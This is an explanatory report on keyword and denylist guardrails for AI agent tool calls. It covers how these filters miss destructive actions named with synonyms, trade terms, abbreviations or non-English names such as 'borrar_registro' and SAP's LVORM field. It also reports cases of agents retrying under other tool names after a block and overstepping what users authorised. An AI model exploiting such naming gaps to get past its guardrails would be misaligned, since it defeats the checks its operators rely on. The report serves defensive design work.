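# Language and Naming Gaps in Keyword-Based Guardrails for AI Agents

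## What a keyword guardrail checks before an agent acts

An AI agent is a language model that can call tools or run commands, for example to search a database, send an email, edit a file or wipe a disk. Developers therefore put guardrails between the model and its tools. A guardrail is any check outside the model that can allow an action, block it, or hold it until a person approves. Many guardrails only compare text. A developer lists forbidden or permitted words, commands and tool names, and software looks for them in each action before the action runs. This kind of guardrail is a lexical filter. It checks an action's surface form, meaning the words and symbols that spell it out, and one action can have many surface forms. A filter that blocks only the word "delete" can miss a deletion written with a synonym, a trade term, a name in Portuguese or an altered spelling.

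Coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all accept rules of this kind. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had written at least one rule by hand to let certain shell commands run without a prompt, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

### From request to execution

The model emits structured requests, which only the developer's application carries out. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes this arrangement as a contract between the two. The application first gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema for its arguments. When the user asks for something, the model picks a tool and fills in the arguments. The application runs the operation and returns the result to the model, and the process repeats until the model stops requesting tools.

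Each proposed action in this loop is a tool call. In Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification of a standard for connecting models to outside systems, a call consists of a tool name and a set of arguments. Suppose a user asks an agent to clear out the test accounts. The model might propose this:

```json
{
  "name": "delete_records",
  "arguments": { "table": "customers", "filter": "status = 'test'" }
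}
```

The guardrail checks this proposed call before it runs. If it allows the call, the records are deleted. If it blocks the call, the agent typically gets an error message and continues pursuing the user's goal with its other tools. A block therefore often doesn't end the attempt, because the agent may propose a second call under a different name.

A filter could read any of several texts along this path. AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* recommends checking incoming messages before the model sees them, the arguments of a tool call before the tool runs, and whatever the tool returns. The choice matters a good deal for a keyword filter, because a request and the command it leads to may use different words. In one incident described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an employee asked an agent to "clean up old branches"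 (lines of work in a code repository), and the agent listed the branches on the remote server and issued a delete. A filter for "delete" would have missed this if it read only the request, but might have caught it if it read the agent's command.

Keywords are a poor guide to risk in retrieved content. A web page or support ticket may use the word "delete" a dozen times without anything being at risk, and a harmful instruction hidden in the page can be written without that word.

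The tool name is the shortest of these texts and the easiest to check. It is an identifier, a name chosen by a programmer, like the names of parameters, tables, fields and files. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that tool names have at most 128 characters and use only unaccented Latin letters, digits, underscores, hyphens and dots. It sets no rule about meaning, so a programmer may call a tool that deletes customer records `delete_records`, `tidy` or `job_17`. The name shown on the screen may also be the wrong one to match. For example, Claude Code displays one of its tools as "Stop Task", but a rule has to use the internal name, `TaskStop`.

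### How a pattern matches

Exact matching is the simplest method. The rule holds one string and triggers only on that string, so a rule for `delete_repo` does not match `delete_repository`.

Prefix matching checks how a command begins. OpenAI's *Rules*, which documents the command rules for its coding agent Codex, describes a rule as a list of words such as `gh`, `pr`, `view`. Codex splits each command into arguments and compares them with the list in order from the start. Anything can follow the prefix, so this one rule covers viewing any pull request (a proposed change to shared code).

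A wildcard, usually an asterisk, stands for any run of characters. Docker's *Permissions*, which covers the company's own agent software, includes the example `github_delete_*`, which matches every tool whose name starts with `github_delete_`. The pattern `*delete*` matches any name that contains "delete". Docker ignores case, whereas the Model Context Protocol recommends treating names as case-sensitive, so anyone writing a filter also has to decide whether case matters.

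Regular expressions are the most flexible of the common methods. They describe text patterns with symbols for alternatives, repetition and position. The gateway in Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* can search a call's arguments for `DROP\s+TABLE`, where `\s+` matches one or more spaces, tabs or line breaks, so the expression finds the database command for deleting a table however widely the two words are spaced. Google's *Policy engine*, the rule system of Gemini CLI, turns all of a call's arguments into a single string and tests a regular expression against it.

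Real systems also process the text before matching it. A shell, the program that runs typed commands, accepts several commands on one line, so a permitted first command could otherwise let a dangerous second one through. Claude Code splits such a line into its parts, then applies a deny rule if any part matches and approves the line automatically only if every part passes. Codex also splits simple chains but treats a more complicated script as a single command.

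### Denylists, allowlists and approval prompts

A denylist blocks the actions it lists and passes everything else, either to later checks or straight to execution. An allowlist permits the actions it lists and blocks everything else or sends it for approval. A denylist therefore lets through a new tool whose name nobody anticipated, while an allowlist stops it. A third list holds actions that always need a person's consent. That consent may not mean much, since Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 97% of the prompts they see.

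"Allow" has two meanings in these systems. Microsoft's gateway refuses every tool not on its allowlist once the list has any entry. In Claude Code, an allow rule only skips the approval prompt, and a call that matches no rule goes to a person or another check.

When a call matches more than one list, the order in which the lists are checked decides the outcome. Anthropic documents the order for Claude Code as deny, then ask, then allow. The first match applies, even if a later rule is narrower. If a user denies all `aws` commands and allows `aws s3 ls`, which only lists stored files, the listing stays blocked. Hooks, which are small programs supplied by the user, inspect a call before the rules are checked and can deny it, but Anthropic specifies that a hook's approval does not skip the deny and ask rules. The session's permission mode then handles any call that no rule has settled. In manual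 mode, Claude Code usually prompts the user. In auto mode, now the usual default, a model called a classifier judges the action. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, a reference checked against the official documentation on 12 November 2026, records one exception, which is that on some setups without central management, an installed extension called a mod can approve a call that a deny rule refuses.

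Other vendors resolve the same conflicts differently. Docker checks deny rules first, then allow, then ask, so a call on both the "allow" and "ask" lists runs without a prompt in Docker but would trigger one in Claude Code. Google gives each rule a priority number and the highest number wins, so an allow rule can outrank a deny rule. OpenAI applies the strictest decision among the matching rules. A rule set copied unchanged from one product to another can therefore give different protection.

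### A filter for "delete", "drop" and "remove"

This report uses the following example from here on. A company runs an agent with access to its database, files and code. Its filter checks only the name of the tool in each call, and blocks the call if that name contains "delete", "drop" or "remove", regardless of case.

People write similar filters in practice. Docker uses the pattern `github_delete_*`, and an approval function in Microsoft's tutorial refuses `delete_repo` and `drop_database`. The example filter stops both of these calls, along with `delete_records`, `removeUser` and any other tool with one of the three verbs in its name. On a small system where one team has named every tool in plain English, it may catch nearly every destructive call.

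The filter matches the spelling of a tool's name, but the company cares whether the call deletes data. Microsoft's tutorial also denies a tool named `rm_rf`, after the Unix command for deleting a folder and everything in it, and that name contains none of the three words. The Model Context Protocol specification has an example tool called `execute_sql`, which runs whatever database command is in its `query` argument. The tool's name is the same whether the query counts customers or deletes the table that holds them, so a filter on names has to treat both calls alike.

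The filter also blocks harmless tools, such as `list_deleted_files`, which only reads, and `remove_highlight`, which changes a colour on a page. It would block `show_dropdown` too, because it matches keywords even inside longer words.

Widening the filter to read arguments helps with `execute_sql` but creates false positives elsewhere. For example, it would block an email in which a customer asks the company to "remove me from your list". Some harmful actions also have no telltale word in any field. Anthropic's default block rules for auto mode include force-pushing over a repository's history, which can destroy colleagues' work even though the verb is only "push". An ordinary push can be routine or a leak, depending on whether the destination is private or public.

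Vendors patch some of these gaps with hand-compiled tables of equivalent names. For PowerShell, Microsoft's command language, Claude Code converts common aliases to the full command name before matching, so a rule for `Get-ChildItem` also covers `gci`, `ls` and `dir`. No comparable table exists for the names that thousands of programmers give their own tools, and the measured gaps in denylists are correspondingly large.

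### Counting the errors

Suppose the agent makes 1,000 tool calls and 20 of them are harmful, which here means they destroy data the user wanted to keep. These figures are invented to show the arithmetic.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful calls | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Harmless calls | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| All calls | 64 | 936 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful calls that the guardrail catches (15 of 20, or 75%). Some authors instead report the false-negative rate, the share of harmful calls that it misses (25%). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless calls that the guardrail wrongly blocks (49 of 980, or 5%). Precision is the share of blocked calls that were harmful (15 of 64, or 23%). More than three in four blocks are therefore mistakes, even though the false-positive rate is only 5%.

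Precision is this low because harmful calls are rare. If *p* is the proportion of calls that are harmful, *R* the recall and *F* the false-positive rate, then

precision = *pR* / (*pR* + (1 − *p*)*F*).

When *p* is 2%, the formula gives the 23% precision above. If *p* falls to 0.2% and the filter stays the same, precision drops to about 3%. An operator can therefore learn very little about a working system from precision measured on a test set in which half the cases are harmful, because the share of harmful cases is likely to be far smaller there.

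Raising recall usually raises the false-positive rate. Adding "clear" to the three words would catch more deletions but also block `clear_search_box`. Anthropic's auto mode has the same trade-off, though it uses a classifier. Its fast first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls by employees and missed 6.6% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user authorised. Adding a slower second stage cut the false-positive rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%, a recall of 83%. With only 52 harmful cases, each one changes recall by about two percentage points. Precision can't be calculated from these results because the harmful actions and the ordinary traffic came from separate collections.

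Somebody also has to decide which calls count as harmful. Many deletions are what the user asked for, and a filter that checks only the tool name cannot distinguish them from unrequested ones. If the user wants test accounts deleted and the filter blocks `delete_records`, that is a false positive, even though the filter matched what its author intended.

### What lexical filters do well

The most obvious advantage of keyword checks is speed. Comparing a short name with a list takes negligible time and doesn't require a call to a model. AWS advises developers to combine quick fixed checks, such as regular expressions and allowlists, with AI-based ones to reduce delays. Anthropic's auto mode likewise lets tools that cannot change anything run without review by its classifier, which uses extra tokens, the units of text that a model processes, on every call it examines.

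Keyword rules also give the same result every time they check the same call, which makes them easy to test. Someone writing Codex rules can attach examples of commands that should and should not match, and Codex checks those examples when it loads the file. A security reviewer can read the whole policy in a few minutes, keep it under version control and trace any block to the line that caused it, which nobody can do with the weights of a neural network. However, a name that gets past the list once will get past it every time until somebody edits the list.

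An agent also cannot talk its way past a keyword filter. Text can mislead a model that judges actions, so Anthropic strips the agent's own prose from its classifier's input. Otherwise, the agent might give a persuasive reason why a deletion was safe, or claim that the user had already approved it. With the example filter, if the tool name contains "drop", no explanation elsewhere in the conversation will change the outcome. However, a tool whose name doesn't match the pattern still gets through.

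The companies that ship these filters make fairly modest claims about them. Docker recommends its permissions to help prevent accidental operations but tells users not to rely on them as a security boundary for untrusted agents. Anthropic describes a deny rule for shell commands as covering "the invocation Claude usually produces", not every possible invocation. Both companies direct users who need a limit that holds to a sandbox, which restricts what a command can reach regardless of its name.

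## How many names one action can have

A keyword filter catches a tool only if the person writing the list thinks of a word that the programmer also used. In *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, Furnas, Landauer and colleagues at Bell Laboratories (1987) measured how often two people pick the same word. They collected names in five areas where people might use a computer, and in every area, two people favoured the same term less than 20% of the time.

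"The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication" estimated that if each command had only one name, chosen by its designer, untrained users would fail to find the command they wanted 80% to 90% of the time. A denylist depends on the same kind of guess, because its author has to predict what tools will be called. Its failures are harder to notice, because a tool whose name the author didn't predict runs without the error message a user would get for typing the wrong command.

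### Asking people to name things

The same four researchers had already published detailed results for four groups of names in *Statistical Semantics*, an article in the Bell System Technical Journal's *Human Factors and Behavioral Science* (1983). The group most relevant to a filter on deletions came from 48 secretarial and high-school students, who looked at text that an author had marked for correction and wrote instructions for another typist. There were 25 kinds of correction, such as deleting a word or moving a paragraph, and the researchers kept only the main verb of each instruction. For the other groups, 337 university students described 50 everyday objects, 30 homemakers put 64 items for sale into categories, and 24 cooks supplied index words for 188 recipes.

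| What people named | Two people chose the same name | Attempts covered by the best single name | Attempts covered by the best three names |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Five editing operations | 7% | 15–16% | 37–38% |
| Everyday objects | 12% | 26–28% | 42–48% |
| Items for sale | 14% | 26–34% | 45–59% |
| Recipes | 18% | 31–36% | 58–67% |

The "best" names are the ones that participants used most often. The lower figure in each range comes from choosing names using half of the answers and testing them on the other half, and the higher figure comes from choosing and testing them on the same answers.

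A designer who picks a name by intuition can expect about the success rate shown in the first column. Asking people for names and using the most popular answer roughly doubles that rate, but even the best single word failed to match most attempts in all four groups.

The typists' most common verb for deletions was "omit", which they used 110 times in roughly 480 descriptions (48 people described ten deletions each), or about 23%. They rarely wrote "delete", and they used "remove" only 21 times, or about 4%. The example filter for "delete", "drop" and "remove" would probably have missed most of these deletions. Even when the same person described the same kind of correction twice, the two verbs matched only 34% of the time.

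Expertise didn't help much. Cookery teachers choosing index words for other experts agreed with each other 11% of the time, while novices writing for novices agreed 32% of the time. The Bell System Technical Journal article also mentions informal demonstrations in which programmers guessed poorly at the names other programmers had given a program. The researchers suggest that people overrate how obvious their own choice is because only one or two alternatives come to mind.

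We shouldn't apply these percentages directly to tool names. The typists had no shared convention, while programmers have used words such as "delete" for decades. People who work together also settle on common terms. Brennan (1996), in *Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog*, reports that people in separate conversations chose the same terms for the same common object only 10% of the time, but that terms varied much less within a conversation. In two experiments, pairs who had agreed on a detailed description of a picture kept exactly the same terms 46% to 52% of the time, even after a shorter name would have been enough. A denylist should therefore work better on tools that one team named together than on tools from unrelated suppliers.

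However, programmers may face little pressure to choose predictable names. In *Natural command names and initial learning* (1983), the source of the text-editing data, Landauer, Galotti and Hartwell had typists with no computer experience spend two hours learning small text editors. The typists performed about equally well whether or not the command names were words people commonly used. An oddly named command can work well for the people who use it every day, so nobody has much reason to rename it just so that a filter can recognize it.

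### How much aliases help

As a remedy, Furnas and colleagues proposed storing many names, or aliases, for each object. According to their introduction, which Durusau quotes on a blog about differences in naming, rich lists of aliases can improve success rates by a factor of three to five. But even 15 names per object covered only 60% to 80% of the words people used for the everyday objects. Brennan cites a figure of about 80% from the 1987 paper for as many as 20 synonyms per command.

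Later experiments on searching gave mixed results. Gomez, Lochbaum and Landauer (1990), in *All the right words*, found that people using a simple search system succeeded markedly more often when each object had many more names. Brooks (1993), in *All the right descriptors*, asked people to match 21 library records with index terms, using seven indexes that ranged from sparse to rich, and found no support for unlimited aliasing. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because extra terms can make an index harder to use.

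A denylist is simpler in this respect, because adding a word can never reduce the number of harmful calls it catches.

### The coverage sum

Suppose we rank the names for an action from most to least common. Let *p*₁ be the share of uses that the most common name covers, *p*₂ the share for the next name, and so on. A list of the *k* most common names then covers

*C*(*k*) = *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₖ.

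Each share is no larger than the one before it, so each added name increases *C*(*k*) by no more than the previous name did. If harmful calls use the names in these proportions, and each call contains exactly one of them, *C*(*k*) is the filter's recall.

This sum for the example filter uses invented shares, which give the original three words the same 75% recall as the earlier invented example.

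| Number of words, *k* | Word added | Share of destructive calls | Coverage, *C*(*k*) |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | delete | 45% | 45% |
| 2 | remove | 18% | 63% |
| 3 | drop | 12% | 75% |
| 4 | clear | 6% | 81% |
| 5 | purge | 4% | 85% |
| 6 | erase | 3% | 88% |
| 7 | destroy | 2% | 90% |
| 8 | wipe | 2% | 92% |

The first three words cover three quarters of the calls, and the next five add only 17 percentage points. If the remaining 8% is spread over eight rare names with 1% each, the guardrail's author would have to think of all eight to cover it.

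The chance that two people pick the same name is the sum of the squared shares, *p*₁² + *p*₂² + …, over all the names in use. For the invented shares this is about 26%, higher than Furnas and colleagues found in any group, so real names could be more scattered than the table suggests. The sum is at least *p*₁², so the share of the most common name, *p*₁, can't exceed the square root of the agreement rate. Even for the recipes, where agreement was 18%, no single word could be expected to cover more than about 42% of attempts.

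In practice, nobody knows every name and how often people use it. Among the descriptions of everyday objects, more than 340 words appeared only once, and the researchers note that collecting more data keeps turning up new words. Someone compiling a denylist from last year's tool names can likewise expect new names this year. Specialist trades and other languages add still more.

The number of false positives a word adds doesn't necessarily shrink along with the number of harmful calls it catches. In the earlier example, 20 of every 1,000 calls are harmful, so a word that covers 1% of harmful calls catches one in every 5,000 calls. If that word also appears in one of every 1,000 harmless calls, the filter blocks about five harmless calls for each harmful call the word catches.

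In the text-editing data, typists used "remove" 21 times for deletions and 34 times for replacements, moves or transpositions. They used "change" 22 times for deletions and 161 times for the other four operations. Adding "change" to a keyword list would have caught about 5% of the deletions, and seven out of eight matches would have been other operations. Brennan gives a similar warning about synonyms, reporting that in an application with 25 commands, two people who used the same term meant the same command only 15% of the time.

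Coverage is also an average over single attempts, so it can make a list look safer than it is. If a list covers 92% of uses and an agent makes three independent attempts under different names, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.92³, or about 22%. Real attempts aren't independent. An agent can only call tools that exist, so it may have no alternative, but an agent that has just received an error is likely to try something different on purpose. A command line gives it many options, because a standard computer comes with hundreds of programs, many with overlapping uses.

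### What real denylists leave open

In *One Goal, Many Commands*, Chen and Lin (2026) tested this on a large scale. They collected 1,709 denylists from GitHub projects, containing 13,332 rules, or about eight per list on average. Of these lists, 1,000 were for Claude Code, 573 for OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, and 136 for Codex.

An operation can be defined by what a command does to the computer, whatever the command's name or usual purpose. Under this definition, two commands perform the same operation if they make the same relevant change. A program designed for one job may be able to produce the effect of another, so a search for synonyms could miss equivalent commands.

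In their terms, a denylist blocks an operation if it stops at least one command that performs it. It *fully* blocks the operation if it stops every command on the machine that can perform it, and *incompletely* blocks it if it stops at least one but not all of them. An operation that no rule touches, such as copying files, doesn't count either way, because the list's author may never have wanted to forbid it.

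Chen and Lin applied these definitions to seven file operations: displaying a file's contents on the screen, writing to a file, creating one, deleting one, copying one, changing its permissions, and changing its owner or group. Depending on the operation, 69.0% to 98.6% of the lists that blocked it at all blocked it only incompletely. Chen and Lin confirmed the gaps by running the commands in a sandbox. They didn't find every command that could get through, so the true rates may be higher.

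One list in the collection had six rules to stop an agent from printing files that hold a program's environment settings, which often include passwords. The rules covered the best-known ways to print a file but missed others. Chen and Lin found a gap in a professionally maintained list too, the one built into Claude Code, and reported it to Anthropic. That list contains commands that can run arbitrary code, which Claude Code in auto mode sends to its classifier even if the user has allowed them.

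Incomplete lists were also common among popular projects. Chen and Lin grouped the lists by how many stars, or public bookmarks, their projects had on GitHub, and every group had an incomplete rate above 44.4% for every operation. Projects with at least 1,000 stars had the lowest rate for four of the seven operations, but there were only 11 of them, so this is weak evidence that popular projects write better lists. When Chen and Lin grouped the lists by agent, every rate exceeded 46.2%.

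An incomplete list can still be useful. A list that stops the three usual ways to delete a file might prevent nearly all accidental deletions. The coverage sum weights each missing command by how often agents use it, while a list fails the definition of full blocking if it misses even one command. Chen and Lin chose the stricter test because they had in mind an attacker who knows the list, can steer the agent's commands (for example, through instructions hidden in a web page), and needs only one gap. Chen and Lin's results don't give the share of ordinary harmful calls that these lists would miss.

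Chen and Lin didn't interview the people who wrote the lists. They inferred the aim from the rules, assuming that someone who blocks one command for an operation wants to block that operation. This seems fair for the six rules about environment files. It is less convincing when a list bans a scripting language, because scripts can do almost anything. Chen and Lin treat such a rule as an attempt to block several separate file operations. If the list's writer was happy for the agent to read files by ordinary means, the list would count as incomplete for reading even though it did what the writer wanted. Some of the measured failures may therefore be deliberate choices, though Chen and Lin don't estimate how many.

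### Why the gaps appear

Chen and Lin tested three possible reasons for the gaps and found support for two of them. One was that list authors don't know the commands they leave out. Chen and Lin ranked commands with the Debian Popularity Contest, a survey of the software installed by users of Debian, a version of Linux. Less popular commands were more likely to get past the lists, especially for reading, writing and creating files. For deletion, however, Chen and Lin write in one passage that popularity makes almost no difference, and in another that the trend holds for all seven operations. Unfamiliarity is therefore a less certain explanation for the gaps in deletion, the operation that the example filter is meant to stop.

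The other supported explanation is that authors deliberately leave multi-purpose commands off the list because the agent needs them for ordinary work. The 35 commands that could perform more than one of the operations got past a median of 664 lists each, compared with 281 for the 109 commands that could perform only one. The difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.006) but small by the usual convention (effect size 0.30).

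This comparison gives only indirect evidence that list writers left versatile commands out deliberately. Chen and Lin added up gaps across all seven operations, so a command that can do four of them had four chances to be counted as a gap, whatever the list writer intended. The result does show that versatile commands get past more lists. Deliberate omission is still plausible, since banning a program that developers use all day would make the agent much less useful.

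Chen and Lin concluded that guardrail authors don't miss commands mainly because the relevant function is hidden. They checked short community-written help pages, which list each command's most common uses. Among commands whose page mentioned the operation, 40.1% were confirmed gaps, compared with 5.7% of commands whose page didn't. For reading files, the figures were 45.0% and 15.3%. Guardrail authors could therefore have found many of the missing commands by reading these pages.

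The evidence against hidden functions is slightly weaker than those percentages make it look. Commands whose help page never mentions reading a file mostly can't read one, so a low rate in that group is unsurprising. The group may also be much larger, so it could contain many of the missed commands despite its lower rate. The test does show that obscurity isn't needed to explain the gaps, and that many of them involve functions the help page mentions.

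### The cost of completing a list

A blocklist's author could in principle add every missing command. Chen and Lin counted how many commands were missing for each operation.

| Operation | Average number of commands to add | Range across lists |
|---|---:|---:|
| Read a file | 217 | 200–222 |
| Create a file | 98 | 63–180 |
| Write to a file | 97 | 5–106 |
| Delete a file | 54 | 38–58 |
| Copy a file | 39 | 27–40 |
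| Change owner or group | 11 | 7–12 |
| Change permissions | 3 | 1–13 |

The range for reading is narrow. Every incomplete list needed at least 200 more commands, so even the best of them covered only a small part of the available commands. Deletion required fewer additions, but 54 extra commands is still about seven times the number of rules in an average list. To fully block every operation it already partly blocked, a list needed 180 more commands on average and as many as 603. That average is lower than the figure for reading alone because some lists don't block reading at all.

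Permissions are the exception because few programs can change them, so a careful denylist author might manage to list all of those programs. How well a denylist can work depends heavily on how many ways there are to perform the action it forbids.

The count of missing commands also understates the work involved, because many of them have legitimate uses, and an agent that can't read, create or write files can't do much programming. Rule writers can limit a rule to certain files, as in the six rules about environment files. This avoids many false positives, but the rule then depends on the spelling of both the command and the file name.

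These figures all come from one reference system, a standard Debian 13.5 image. A developer's laptop with more software installed would probably need a longer list, and a stripped-down server a shorter one. Installing another program on a machine could also make a complete list incomplete. The study left out network operations, such as sending a file to an outside address, because testing them would have required simulated servers. Chen and Lin suggest combining the lists with other controls, including sandboxes.

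## Domain jargon and names in other languages

A standard Debian system comes with a fixed set of programs, so Chen and Lin could search it for commands that a denylist had missed. Nobody can search custom tools this way, because any programmer can write a new one for any trade and name it in any language. Whoever compiles a keyword list for many companies will never see most of these tools.

### Who chooses the names

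Many tools come from people with no connection to the company that runs the agent. In *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, Li and Gao (2025) collected 67,057 servers from six public registries. Servers are the programs that offer tools through the protocol. Individual developers can publish servers in these registries, and Li and Gao describe the vetting as weak. A tool's name can also change after installation, because agent applications fetch the latest names and descriptions when they restart.

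The tools also serve many lines of work. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, examined 1,856 tools from 100 popular server projects. Developer tools made up 29% of the projects, design 18% and data management 17%, and the rest covered areas such as office work, social media and device control. Tools with access to databases, files and terminals appeared across these fields. The sources are also international. Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset*, gathered 3,571 real APIs (interfaces that let one program use another) from 40 countries.

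Parameters and database fields are often older than the agent. A company may have bought its accounting system from one supplier and inherited its stock database from a team that left years ago. A developer who connects an agent to these systems often reuses the existing field names because the database requires them.

The application that runs the agent can also alter a name. Li and Gao give the example `mcp_server2_add`, where the application has put a prefix and the server's name before the tool name `add`. Under that scheme, the filter for "delete", "drop" and "remove" would block every tool on a server called `dropbox`, including one called `list_files`.

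### Trade terms, euphemisms and abbreviations

Trades have their own words for getting rid of things. Librarians "weed" a collection, museums "deaccession" an object, and accountants "void" an invoice. In a common email standard, the "expunge" command permanently removes messages a user has marked as deleted. Database administrators "truncate" a table to empty it. A librarian would immediately see what `weed_catalogue` does, but a security engineer writing a keyword list for hundreds of customers might never think of the word.

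Euphemisms are harder to handle because their meaning varies even among people who know them. To "archive" an email usually means moving it out of the inbox, but to "archive" old orders can mean copying them to cheaper storage and then deleting the originals. A company that "sunsets" a product might stop selling it, or it might shut the service down and erase the customers' data. The word alone doesn't show which meaning is intended, so if the example filter blocked "archive", it would stop a lot of ordinary email sorting, and if it didn't, it would miss some deletions.

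Some plain words have the same problem. In a database, to "drop" a table is to destroy it, but `schedule_drop` in a delivery company's software might arrange for a driver to leave a parcel. A tool that "clears" a form empties it, while a bank "clears" a payment by settling it. "Terminate" can mean ending a computer process or somebody's employment. If a filter covers several departments, one of these words may have high precision in one department and almost none in another.

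Programmers also shorten words. The example filter would miss `del_cust`, `rm_usr` and `DLTF`, a command that deletes a file on IBM business computers. Adding short patterns is a poor remedy when the filter matches inside longer words, because "del" appears in "model", "delivery" and "delay", and "rm" appears in "form", "confirm" and "permission". Matching only whole words separated by underscores would avoid these errors, but the filter would then miss `delcust`.

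### A Spanish tool and a German field

Suppose the company from the running example opens an office in Madrid, and a programmer there adds a tool called `borrar_registro`, Spanish for "delete record". When the agent proposes a call to it, the filter finds none of its three keywords and lets the call through. The programmer chose an ordinary name, and nobody was trying to evade the filter. The model can work out what the tool does from its name and description, even if the user wrote in English.

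The list needs several verbs for each language, because programmers choose different names for the same operation. In Spanish, adding "borrar" would miss a delete function that another programmer might name `eliminar_registro` or `suprimir_registro`. A shorter pattern, "borra", would catch more forms of the verb but also block `guardar_borrador`, which saves a draft.

The filter occasionally catches a Spanish name by luck. It blocks `remover_usuario` ("remove user") because the name contains "remove". But "remover" also means "to stir", so the filter would also block a recipe company's `remover_mezcla` ("stir the mixture"). The same problem can occur in Dutch, where "drop" means liquorice.

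A harder case comes from SAP, a German company whose software many large firms use to manage stock, orders and accounts. Its records for materials, meaning the products and parts a firm handles, have a field called LVORM. The name is generally understood as short for *Löschvormerkung*, roughly "deletion mark". Putting an X in the field marks the record for deletion. An agent with an invented tool for editing these records might propose this:

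```json
{
  "name": "update_material",
  "arguments": { "material": "10482", "LVORM": "X" }
}
```

The tool's name contains "update", and an agent might use the same tool to correct a weight or a supplier's address a hundred times a day. Checking the arguments wouldn't help the example filter, because they contain no English verb. Adding the German verb "löschen" to the filter wouldn't help either, because the abbreviation keeps only the verb's first letter.

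A rule for LVORM also has to check the field's value. An X marks the record for deletion and a blank removes the mark, so a filter that blocks every call containing "LVORM" would also stop an agent from undoing its own mistake. Databases that record deletions in a field such as `deleted_at` have the same problem. Emptying that field restores the record, but a filter for "delete" would block the call.

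An LVORM update may also cause harm much later. The mark leaves the record in place until somebody runs a separate archiving job, which can then remove it. That job may run weeks after the agent's call and may not pass through the agent's guardrail. Firms customise SAP heavily, so an operator should check SAP's documentation and its own system to see what the mark triggers before writing a rule about it.

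Any Spanish speaker could have told the filter's author about "borrar", but the author would need to ask someone who knows SAP about LVORM.

### How common non-English names are in code

The best available count suggests that non-English names are rare in public code, though it leaves out Spanish. In *Write in English, Nobody Understands Your Language Here*, Bhuiyan, Bala Kumar and Staicu (2026) sampled 385 code changes a month from GitHub between January 2015 and May 2025. They split each file into identifiers, comments and string literals (text in quotation marks), used Google's translation service to detect the language, and kept only results with at least 90% confidence.

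The share of files with non-English identifiers rose from 0.14% in 2015 to 0.28% in 2025, and function names stayed almost entirely English. The share with non-English comments rose much more, from 3.6% to 11.9%, and the share with non-English string literals rose from 3.2% to 9.6%. Bhuiyan and colleagues suggest that programmers stick to English names partly because some languages and tools long had poor support for other scripts, and partly because switching keyboard layouts slows them down.

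The doubling in identifiers is weak evidence of a trend. If each sampled change contributed about one file, 0.14% of the 2015 sample is six or seven files, and 0.28% of the shorter 2025 sample is about five.

The low rates are also little evidence about names like `borrar_registro`, because Bhuiyan and colleagues analyzed only languages in non-Latin scripts. Short texts in English, French and Spanish share too many words for reliable detection. The figures therefore leave out Spanish, Portuguese, German and Indonesian names, and would also leave out a Chinese name spelled in Latin letters. The researchers call their estimates conservative lower bounds.

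Private code may contain more non-English text than open-source code. Bhuiyan and colleagues cite an earlier study of 23 software projects, in which Pawelka and others found some non-English text in industry projects and almost none in open-source ones. That makes sense, since open-source maintainers want contributors from everywhere, which a company doesn't need for an internal payroll system. Agents that work inside companies will often deal with internal code.

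It isn't clear which row of the GitHub results applies to tool names. In an example from Shi and colleagues, the developer registers a tool by putting its name in quotation marks, so the GitHub study would have counted that name as a string literal. But most string literals are messages for users, so 9.6% isn't a sensible estimate for tool names either. The study also didn't count abbreviations, so it gives no rate for names like `del_cust` or LVORM.

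### What naming rules allow

The Model Context Protocol's naming rule restricts the alphabet but not the language, so the Spanish name `borrar_registro` ("delete record") complies. A Chinese developer who wants to use 删除 ("delete") can either choose an English word or romanize it as `shanchu`, and the Russian удалить ("delete") becomes `udalit`. A filter that relies on script to detect foreign names will miss all of these. According to the protocol proposal that introduced a naming rule, the permitted characters came from patterns in major applications, and the ban on spaces and commas was meant to prevent parsing errors.

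The protocol doesn't require transliteration. It says only that names "should" follow the rule, and the official Python toolkit has a check, documented in Model Context Protocol's *tool_name_validation*, that returns warnings about names that don't. Other software can be stricter. In *Clarifying tool name rules for MCP and OpenAI APIs*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user quotes a validation pattern that accepts only unaccented Latin letters, digits, underscores and hyphens. Another reports that the interface rejected a 66-character name because the limit was 64. Developers whose tools have to work with such an interface must transliterate or translate any name in another script. A bug report about the code editor Cursor, *Cursor incorrectly filters out MCP tool names containing dots (.) and hyphens*, describes a warning about names with dots, although the protocol permits dots.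 These are users' reports, and the companies may have changed the rules since.

The version of the protocol released in July also puts tool names in a header, a short label attached to each request (Model Context Protocol, 2026). This lets a gateway sort requests by tool name without reading the rest of the message, according to Zuplo, which sells software for managing such traffic. But a name outside the basic Latin character set is sent in Base64, an encoding that looks like a jumble of letters and digits. Unless the gateway decodes the name before comparing it with a list, even a correct Chinese keyword will never match.

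The rules on tool names don't apply to argument text, so a customer's name, a search phrase or a status can be in Thai or Arabic. This matters when a filter checks more than the tool's name.

### What multilingual benchmarks show

Researchers who test agents in several languages usually keep the tool names in English. *BABELARENA* (Kuang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) adapted 699 tasks to 23 languages but left every tool and argument name unchanged. On a benchmark like this, a filter that checks only tool names would check the same English words whether the user wrote in Tamil or French. The user's language therefore makes little difference to such a filter if the programmers named their tools in English.

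Arguments are more exposed because models tend to copy the user's words into them. Luo, Kutralingam and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Lost in Execution* with Chinese, Hindi and Igbo, a Nigerian language with little digital text. They used an English benchmark in which a model must choose between several functions and fill in the parameters. They translated the users' requests but kept the function names, parameter names and descriptions in English. They ran 13 models and counted a call as correct only if it exactly matched the expected English call.

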